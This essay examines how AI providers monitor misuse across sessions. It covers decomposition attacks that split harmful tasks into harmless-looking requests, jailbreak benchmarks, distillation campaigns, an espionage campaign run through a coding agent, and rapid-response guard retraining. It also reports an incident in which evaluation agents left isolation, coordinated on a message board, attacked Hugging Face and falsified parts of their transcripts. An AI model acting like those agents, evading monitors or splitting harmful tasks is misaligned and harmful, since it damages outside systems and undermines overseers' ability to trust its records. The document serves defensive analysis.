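Even if the privacy problems were solved, a single company would still decide what millions of people may ask, and its mistakes would affect all of them at once. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had sometimes mistaken combat statistics from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons for harmful content, and ordinary programming questions for hacking attempts. A person who makes such a mistake affects one conversation, but in a fleet that handles 10 million sessions a day, a new rule that wrongly stops 1% of them would stop 100,000 a day, including some where an agent is in the middle of a job.

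The security industry has already had a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for intrusions. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company sends small files of detection rules, often several times a day, to keep up with new attacks. These files are separate from updates to the program.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file of rules to Windows computers. A new rule in the file checked 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's program on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never had to read it. The new rule made the program read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows. An automatic check had approved the file because the check had also been designed for 21 inputs.

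CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to restart many of them by hand to delete it. Customers who had chosen older, better-tested versions of the program were affected too, because that choice didn't apply to rule files.

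The obvious remedy is a staged rollout, which CrowdStrike adopted afterwards. If it had first sent the file to a random 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting leaves the other 99% exposed for longer to whatever attack the new rule was meant to stop, but an hour's delay for most customers would have done very little harm that morning.

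An AI provider would probably recover faster than CrowdStrike's customers did. It runs the models on its own servers, so it can withdraw a bad rule without needing physical access to customers' machines, and users can repeat requests that a guard wrongly refused. The effects of a ban are harder to reverse if the customer has missed a deadline or lost an agent's unfinished work. Quick updates are therefore less risky for rules that block requests than for rules that close accounts.

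The outage is a weaker argument against fleet-wide monitoring than it first appears, because request-level guards are also updated centrally and every copy of the model gets the same version. If Anthropic shipped a faulty constitutional classifier to the whole fleet at once, it could cause the same kind of failure without comparing any accounts. The outage illustrates a risk of fast central updates to any layer.

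### What only a central monitor puts at risk

When many people's conversations are stored together, one break-in can expose them all. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. Systems built for official surveillance have also exposed data. In 2024, American authorities announced that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that the police had sought under court orders.

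An intruder who takes control of the monitor could read what it collects, learn what sets off an alarm, or switch off the alarms for their own accounts. Employees have similar opportunities. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a system like Clio for inappropriate monitoring, and cite access controls and short retention as their safeguards.

People may also change what they ask when they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and most of the missing readers presumably had ordinary reasons for their interest. A company that can only close an account may frighten people less than a government does, but the difference is smaller if the company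 also refers users to the police. Someone who wants help resisting violent thoughts might avoid a chatbot that could call the police, and no count of referrals would include that person.

### Checking the watchers

Users can appeal a ban at OpenAI, but an appeal works best when users know what they are accused of. Providers have good reason to be vague, since an explanation would also teach attackers what to avoid. An outside reviewer who can see the evidence and has no wish to evade the monitor could check decisions that users can't.

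Outside scrutiny of the laboratories grew in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

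These groups specialize in studying what models do, which helps them test whether a monitor catches misbehaving agents. A critic of surveillance would want other figures, such as how often staff open private chats and how many bans the company later reverses. An evaluator with access to internal systems could collect those figures, but only if its agreement covered them.

Privacy regulators can demand answers without a company's consent, though their findings may come late. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives four Canadian regulators' findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four accepted that using people's chats to improve the models served a legitimate need, but three found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. All four also found that OpenAI had released the models without a final policy on how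 long to keep personal information. The investigation covered training data, not safety monitoring. Its findings appeared in May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

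## Whether a provider can tell which requests belong together

A stored record of conversations helps against distributed misuse only if the provider can work out which requests serve the same person, and the requests may not reveal this. Suppose a newspaper runs a prize crossword with 30 clues, and a provider trains its model to refuse to solve it. The model refuses a user who uploads the whole grid. But "a river in France, five letters" is an ordinary question that people also ask for homework or a pub quiz. If the model answers it, it may give a cheat one thirtieth of the solution, but refusing would frustrate everyone who asks for other reasons. A better classifier won't help, because they all send the same question.

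The cheat is much easier to spot if all 30 questions come from one account.

### When one account sends every part

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well a monitor does in this easier case. They first needed suitable questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so an attacker had no refusals to get around. Other tests were so easy that a small model without safeguards could pass them. The team therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of questions that strong models can answer but refuse to, and that weak models get wrong:

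1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful.
2. The researchers kept a question if several strong models that don't refuse such requests agreed on the answer.
3. They then kept it only if Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it.
4. Finally, they kept it only if weak models answered incorrectly in at least four of five runs.

The paper's main text reports 4,800 candidates, of which 4,042 passed the second step and 1,227 the third, leaving 50 biology questions at the end. Its appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions. The team relied on agreement between models instead of checking the answers, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

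The benchmark measures *misuse uplift*, the extra help that an attacker gets from the strong model:

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model gets right alone. Splitting the biology questions into harmless-looking parts raised the score with GPT-5 from 1.3% to as much as 50.6%, while the weak model alone did little better than random guessing.

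The benchmark also measures how easily a monitor can detect the attacker. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the split-up requests when it read them one at a time, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 on the split-up requests and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then judged whole users. Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 requests. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a language model to read together. With Llama-3-70B, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the gain from keeping past requests depended on how well the model could use them.

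A score of 0.86 means the monitor would rank a random harmless user as more suspicious than a random attacker 14% of the time. That is far too often for automatic bans in a fleet where attackers are rare. The test was hard in one respect, because the harmless users also asked about hazardous subjects. But false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's history. The scores also assume that the provider can trace every request to one user. The team acknowledges that an attacker might use several accounts, but argues that opening them takes effort and money and may itself look unusual.

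### When the record is the same either way

Suppose 30 accounts each ask about a different crossword clue. The accounts may belong to 30 strangers or to one cheat who copies all the answers into one grid. The text, timing and account details could be identical in both cases.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, presents a proof about this problem. It distinguishes a *linkable group*, the requests that a provider can connect, from an *access coalition*, the requests whose answers reach the same person. The harm depends on the access coalition, but the provider sees only the linkable groups.

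Let O be everything the provider can observe. If O is equally likely in both cases, then

P(block | cheat) = P(block | strangers)

because the monitor bases its decision on O alone, perhaps with some randomness of its own. It will therefore interrupt the strangers exactly as often as it stops the cheat. More computing power doesn't change this, and neither does anything the provider calculates from O, such as embeddings, suspicion scores or the model's internal activations. These can help a monitor recognize a dangerous subject, but they contain no new information about where the answers go.

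A provider can still stop such an attack if it accepts the cost to honest users. Suppose that for each clue, 20 innocent people ask the same question as the cheat. Withholding one answer is enough to leave the grid incomplete, but the provider has to refuse that clue to all 21 people. If it does so half the time, it stops half of the cheats and refuses ten innocent people on average. When an attacker gets only one try at each part, the best possible result is

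attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of innocent requests refused and D is the number the provider would have to refuse to stop every attack. In this example, B is 10 and D is 20.

The Johns Hopkins team calculated what share of harmless requests a provider would have to refuse to stop every attack, using 91 programming tasks that models refuse and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. Even an ideal monitor, which always recognizes what a request would provide, would have to refuse 17.5% of the harmless requests. If those requests came from stable groups that the provider recognized, and it did not recognize the attacker, the share would fall to about 0.8%. But even with this advantage, 37% of attacks would succeed if the attacker could try each part twice and the provider refused no more than 1% of the harmless requests.

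The team tested ten policies, including a baseline with no defence. None of them reliably stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functionality and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A hypothetical monitor that knew who received each answer would stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

Nobody knows how often real attackers resemble this worst case, because no public data shows which users pool their answers. The team constructed its harmless requests to match the attackers' requests. The online stateful monitor caught many campaigns by their content, but the harmless traffic in its tests was not chosen to match the parts of the attack. Content can therefore connect requests when few other people want the same things, but not when many do.

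The 17.5% also applies only to people who want that functionality. If they send 1% of a fleet's 10 million daily requests, the provider would refuse about 17,500 harmless requests a day, or 0.18% of the total. Most would presumably come from legitimate specialists, such as security engineers, who would then have good reason to switch to another provider.

### Checking identity

To do better, a provider needs evidence from outside the record. An identity check that each person can pass only once would limit the cheat to one account instead of 30.

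TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic began introducing such checks in April 2026, which worried some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy or digital ID, and a phone in case they have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic verifies identity for certain capabilities and as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of its users will have to verify their identity.

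An identity check requires honest users to trust one more company with their passport and an image of their face. Someone without a valid physical document may lose access, and the privacy objections to storing conversations become stronger when each conversation has a verified name attached. An identity check also can't link several real people who work together, because each has their own passport. If a business has thousands of customers behind one account, verifying the business doesn't identify any of them.

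### Trusted access for sensitive work

A provider can limit these drawbacks by checking only the people who want its riskiest help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the software or attack it. OpenAI accepts that its restrictions had obstructed honest work. In April, the company expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

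The programme is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI offers two tiers above the standard one, and its newest general models require the higher tier:

| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
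| Daybreak Red | Businesses only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Trusted access moves honest specialists into groups the provider recognizes, so the provider can refuse more requests from everyone else, although it doesn't reveal who is behind an ordinary account. In the Johns Hopkins example, the provider could always withhold one necessary part of each task from unverified users, so repeated attempts wouldn't help an attacker. But to keep wrongful refusals below 1%, about 94% of the honest requests would have to come from verified customers. This calculation assumes no attacker passes the checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns applicants that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

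OpenAI's rules help link each request to a customer the company has vetted. Customers can't resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders, and approval doesn't give them zero data retention. Individuals need a physical security key, which makes a verified account harder to steal. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration and doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone.

All this is a considerable burden for a freelance security researcher, who must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, buy the key and pass an identity check. A researcher who loses every key and recovery code can lose the account permanently. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain why it failed. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, though by November it was offering some applicants another attempt. OpenAI also removed some users' access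 because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

Larger organizations can absorb these costs more easily. For those that can't, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. A subsidy doesn't help an honest researcher who lives in an excluded region or has no acceptable ID.

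### Fees, payment cards and devices

Charging for each account makes it expensive to use many. If an account costs $20, the crossword cheat pays $600 for 30 of them, while an honest user pays $20 once. The fee would deter someone who wants a small prize, but not a criminal who expects to steal millions. It would also end free access, which matters most to students and people in poorer countries.

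A provider could instead make new accounts wait before they get sensitive help. Honest users would lose time rather than money, but the delay could be serious for a hospital that signs up on the day someone attacks its systems.

Payment and device signals burden users less because the provider already has many of them. Two accounts that share a card or a computer may belong to one person. Network addresses could also help Magnet connect activity across several accounts, but Isak and Dressman leave that to future work.

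These signals also connect people who aren't working together. A family may share a card, and a university may put thousands of students behind one network address. If 30 of those students each ask about a different crossword clue, a monitor that treats the address as one person will mistake their requests for one person's attempt to solve the whole puzzle. Social networks reduce such mistakes by combining many weak signals, but a provider that does the same has to collect more data about everyone.

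### Sharing between providers

Even if a company could link all the related requests it receives, it couldn't detect a task that someone had split between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini unless the companies shared information. The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that set up a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Members may share vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and signs of threats, such as possible threat actors and technical indicators, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

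Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that all six members had joined the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Meserole also said that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gone further in April, announcing that they would exchange information about Chinese-linked efforts to steal their technology (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026).

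Sharing the names of suspects works only after one company has become suspicious. If each provider receives a few harmless-looking requests, none has a reason to raise an alarm. To find the pattern, the companies would have to compare the traffic of ordinary customers, which is much more intrusive. They would still miss anything sent to a provider outside the group, such as xAI. If one company flagged a customer by mistake, that customer could lose access at several and might have to appeal to each separately.

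## What cross-session detection has found in practice

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues explain that no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio grouped conversations together, which made the pattern across accounts visible. Anthropic removed the network. It hasn't published how long the spammers had been active or how many accounts they had. Anthropic also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude without permission.

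A single session sometimes contains more evidence than it first seems to. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic reports that the deception wasn't visible from inside any exchange. Yet in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, and stayed in character anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

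Cross-session analysis can involve a single customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients. Claude decided which real users' posts each fake persona should like, share or comment on. Investigators studied the operation using Clio, classifiers and layered summaries of many conversations, then banned the operator. The fake accounts were on social networks, not Claude, so all the traffic to Claude may have come from one customer. A single session in which Claude managed an invented political persona might also have raised suspicion on its own.

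### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers, whom Anthropic believes to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its coding agent, Claude Code. They posed as security testers, and their software split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

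Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, but it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes the detection to the attack's "sustained nature". Over the next ten days, investigators determined its extent, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. A handful of intrusions had succeeded, and the group appears to have passed its access to the compromised systems to other teams, which a ban on Claude accounts couldn't reverse.

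Even a much faster investigation might have come too late for some victims. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and two to six hours to extract a database. An attack on one target could therefore be over in three to ten hours, plus a few minutes of human approval. (Claude also slowed the group down by inventing some results, including passwords that didn't work.)

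Brown and colleagues cite this campaign as a case in which Anthropic had to combine evidence from separate sessions. That is probably true of the investigation, but Anthropic may not have needed combined evidence to first detect the activity. At its peak, the group made several requests per second, which Anthropic could have detected with a simple limit on each account's activity if the traffic came from few accounts. The case is therefore better evidence for keeping a history of each account than for comparing the content of different customers' conversations.

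### Accounts that copy a model's outputs

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which an active programmer might reach alone. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst.

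Anthropic identified the accounts mainly by what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company, and other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Many of these signals can be detected without reading conversations, which suggests that a provider could do part of this work without a large archive of text. But Anthropic also relied on the content, because tens of thousands of prompts aimed at the same narrow skill looked unlike normal use.

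Anthropic gives no start dates for these three campaigns. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data and had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

By September, the numbers were far larger:

| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
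|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The increase could mean that the laboratories copied more, that Anthropic became better at detecting them, or both. Either way, detection and bans hadn't ended the problem. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

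Bans didn't reliably stop attackers from practicing either, although Redwood Research's proposal depends on bans doing so. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to get Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few successful methods in a larger campaign.

Request-level guards could help in some of these cases. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, so a classifier could recognize the attempt without seeing any other account. Anthropic has built such classifiers, and Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. Stronger safeguards also led Zhipu to give up on copying Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. It switched to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it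 judged to be weaker.

OpenAI and Google have also reported copying. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Google published an account of such attacks in 2026. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic mistook ordinary bulk customers for copiers, though all three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse.

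The investigations also exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Some contained working passwords, and one user had uploaded surveillance records of a single person. Bans can also affect unrelated customers, because the resellers that supply these laboratories mix their customers' traffic together.

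### When the agents themselves are the source

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

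On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an earlier message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations and replaced the affected system, which erased the board. It allowed experiments to resume on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had created a new board.

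The attack began in earnest on 11 July and ended two days later, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools for much of this work. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's system uses a language model to sort security records and then looks for connections between them. This was useful because the attack consisted of many thousands of small actions from short-lived machines. OpenAI also detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour, but has since conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

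### One agent's record and many

OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Many contained passages that a monitor could have flagged as alarming without comparing agents. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Others expressed great excitement at finding the message board.

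OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this. The incident therefore doesn't show that request-level guards fail against such behaviour.

By comparing agents' records, METR found that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test, because the results might help the others. A single agent's record might show that it had accepted such a risk, but METR had to trace messages between agents to find which one had proposed the experiment and which ones used the result.

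Looking across sessions also showed how urgent the situation was. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Someone reading only one transcript might have stopped one misbehaving agent while hundreds of others carried on.

The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but METR can't rule out better-hidden ones. Those transcripts could have misled a monitor that relied only on the actions listed in them. The board was a second source of evidence because agents discussed and shared their methods there.

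Individual instances provided little protection. METR found one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part, but its decision didn't stop the others. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

Linking the agents should have been much easier than linking a criminal's accounts, because OpenAI ran all of them, could read their reasoning, and had no customers' privacy to consider. Its tool did raise an alarm in June. The most important failure at that point was the decision to let the evaluation continue, which a more sensitive monitor might not have changed. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the company's safeguards and investigation process, so the public account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

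Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Clio's cost per conversation is more than 600,000 times lower. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but the gap explains why a provider can summarize its whole fleet and still investigate only a tiny part of it.

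METR also had to rely on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. These instances made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' account of events. METR was able to correct some errors with more complete data. For example, it first thought the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project, and discovered the mistake only on its third visit, when it had a larger set of transcripts.

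### Why the published cases don't give a detection rate

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", and it selected the cases in its March 2025 report because they illustrated new trends. Publication can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic used its February disclosure about copying to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. The published cases therefore can't show how common distributed misuse is, though none of this makes them false.

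Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but even a total this large doesn't show what share of such accounts it caught. The share would be 83% if 1,000 accounts misused Claude in this way, and 8% if 10,000 did. The total also combines accounts found by automated safeguards with those found by investigators, so it doesn't measure cross-session detection separately.

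The known cases probably overrepresent large operations. The spam network, the dating apps and the copying campaigns were all automated, and the espionage group made thousands of requests at its peak. These cases provide little evidence that a monitor would find an attacker who sends 50 harmless-looking requests over several months.

Several of the detections also came after harm had begun. By the time the companies acted, spies had broken into organizations, dating-app users had paid to talk to software, and agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. A monitor can still limit the damage at this stage, but a count of detected campaigns includes these cases on the same terms as campaigns stopped before they did any harm.

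A broad search also turns up many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. A provider that publishes only the worrying projects doesn't show how many innocent people its search also turned up.

### What a provider would have to publish

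In the laboratory, Brown and colleagues could calculate recall because they had planted every attack. A provider could estimate recall on its real traffic by hiring outsiders to run harmless imitations of distributed attacks in it, without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 16 of 20, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to 71% to 87%. The result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers, so the tests would need to include small, slow campaigns.

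A provider could also estimate how many real campaigns it has missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. If one method finds n₁ campaigns, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose automated clustering finds 60 campaigns, human investigators find 40, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 80 different campaigns, and the estimated total is 120, so about 40 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the same conspicuous campaigns.

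Recall alone wouldn't settle whether cross-session monitoring is worth its costs. A provider would also need to publish:

- how many accounts it flagged, how many it banned, and how many bans it later reversed;
- how long each campaign ran before the first alarm, and how long it took to close the last account;
- how much harm had already occurred at the first alarm;
- whether the first warning came from a request-level guard, a cross-session monitor, a victim or another outsider;
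- whether a request-level guard had flagged any of the campaign's sessions, even if nobody followed it up.

The last figure would help most in deciding between the two approaches. Suppose a provider finds 100 campaigns, and its request-level guards had already flagged at least one session in 90 of them. Better follow-up of those alarms might have caught most of the 90, so the main reason to compare everyone's sessions would be the other ten. If the guards had flagged sessions in only ten campaigns, cross-session monitoring would be much harder to replace.

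## How a defence learns from a few observed attacks

A monitor that detects an attack too late for its first victim can still protect later ones, because the provider can use the attack as a training example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers rely on learning from observed attacks instead of trying to build an unbeatable defence. They had little hope of an unbeatable defence because attackers had broken one leading defence within hours of its release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had made limited progress.

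Their version of rapid response has five steps:

1. The provider discovers that an attack got past its guard.
2. A language model writes many variants of the attack, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The provider updates the guard using these variants and a set of ordinary requests.
4. It checks how often the new guard refuses harmless traffic.
5. It deploys the new guard.

Rapid response can learn from an attack seen anywhere in the fleet, and the provider doesn't need to know who sent it or what else they asked for. The difficulty of linking requests to the same sender, which limits the detection of distributed misuse, therefore matters much less here. But rapid response does little against distributed misuse, because the individual requests look harmless and training a guard to block them would mostly teach it to refuse honest users.

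### Six kinds of attack

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, which contains six families of jailbreak. Some disguise or encode a harmful request, for example, while others lead up to it over several turns. Each family also has a modified version, kept out of the defence's training, to imitate an attacker who adapts an old jailbreak. The researchers ran the attacks on 100 harmful requests for training, another 100 for testing, and a third 100 for the modified versions.

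The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each sat behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads the user's request before the model does. For each family, a larger Llama model summarized how an observed attack worked and then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants. The researchers compared five ways of using them:

| Defence | How it uses the variants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Trains the classifier on them | Lowest success rates on both familiar attacks and unseen versions |
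| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match them | Cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on unseen versions |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings | Also much weaker on unseen versions |
| Guard with examples | Shows the classifier the five most similar attacks | Lost less of its effect on unseen versions than the two simple filters |
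| Added instruction | Appends a protective text to the user's request | Sometimes did better on unseen versions, but gained little from extra variants |

After seeing one example from each family, the retrained guard reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unseen versions. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of variants. Variants also roughly halved the attack success rate against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped the retrained guard too, but less consistently than using more variants did.

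These percentages are reductions from the original success rate, and an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the update. A familiar version would now work 0.2% of the time and an unseen one 3.2%. In 20 independent tries, the attacker would have a 4% chance of at least one success with the familiar version and 48% with the unseen one. Rapid response therefore works much better if the provider also bans people who keep trying.

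To measure how often the defences refused harmless requests, Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of requests to ChatGPT from which its creators had filtered inappropriate content. All five defences refused more of these requests than before, though the increase was minimal for the retrained guard. That guard had been trained partly on other WildChat requests, so it may do worse on other kinds of harmless requests.

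The results date from 2024 and concern models that are now far behind the best. The defender also starts with a set of successful attacks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a provider would notice them. The researchers fixed the unseen versions in advance, but a real attacker could study the updated guard and look for attacks it still misses.

### Use in working systems

Anthropic has since adopted rapid response for its constitutional classifiers. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company assesses how severe a new jailbreak is before deciding how quickly to respond. It later drafted a common severity scale with partner organizations.

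Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier ones and trained a guard on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than the benchmark in one respect, because the researchers did not choose how the later attacks differed from the earlier ones. However, the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained guard, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

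The update also made the guard stricter on legitimate science, raising false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless biology would probably correct this. Without that correction, a provider that updates its guard every few weeks could gradually make it useless to biologists, even if each update looked acceptable by itself.

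A more automated version has been running since April 2026 at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system looks for two kinds of gap in the company's guard. Sangfor finds new disguises for familiar harms mostly through customers' reports, its own tests and published research. New kinds of harm are harder to notice because the requests may use ordinary language. To find them, the system embeds each conversation and measures its average distance from the ten closest examples in the guard's training data. It groups the conversations that are unusually far away and shows a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. This is a form of fleet-wide monitoring, since a group of similar conversations may reveal a subject missing from the guard's training data, even though one odd conversation means little by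 itself.

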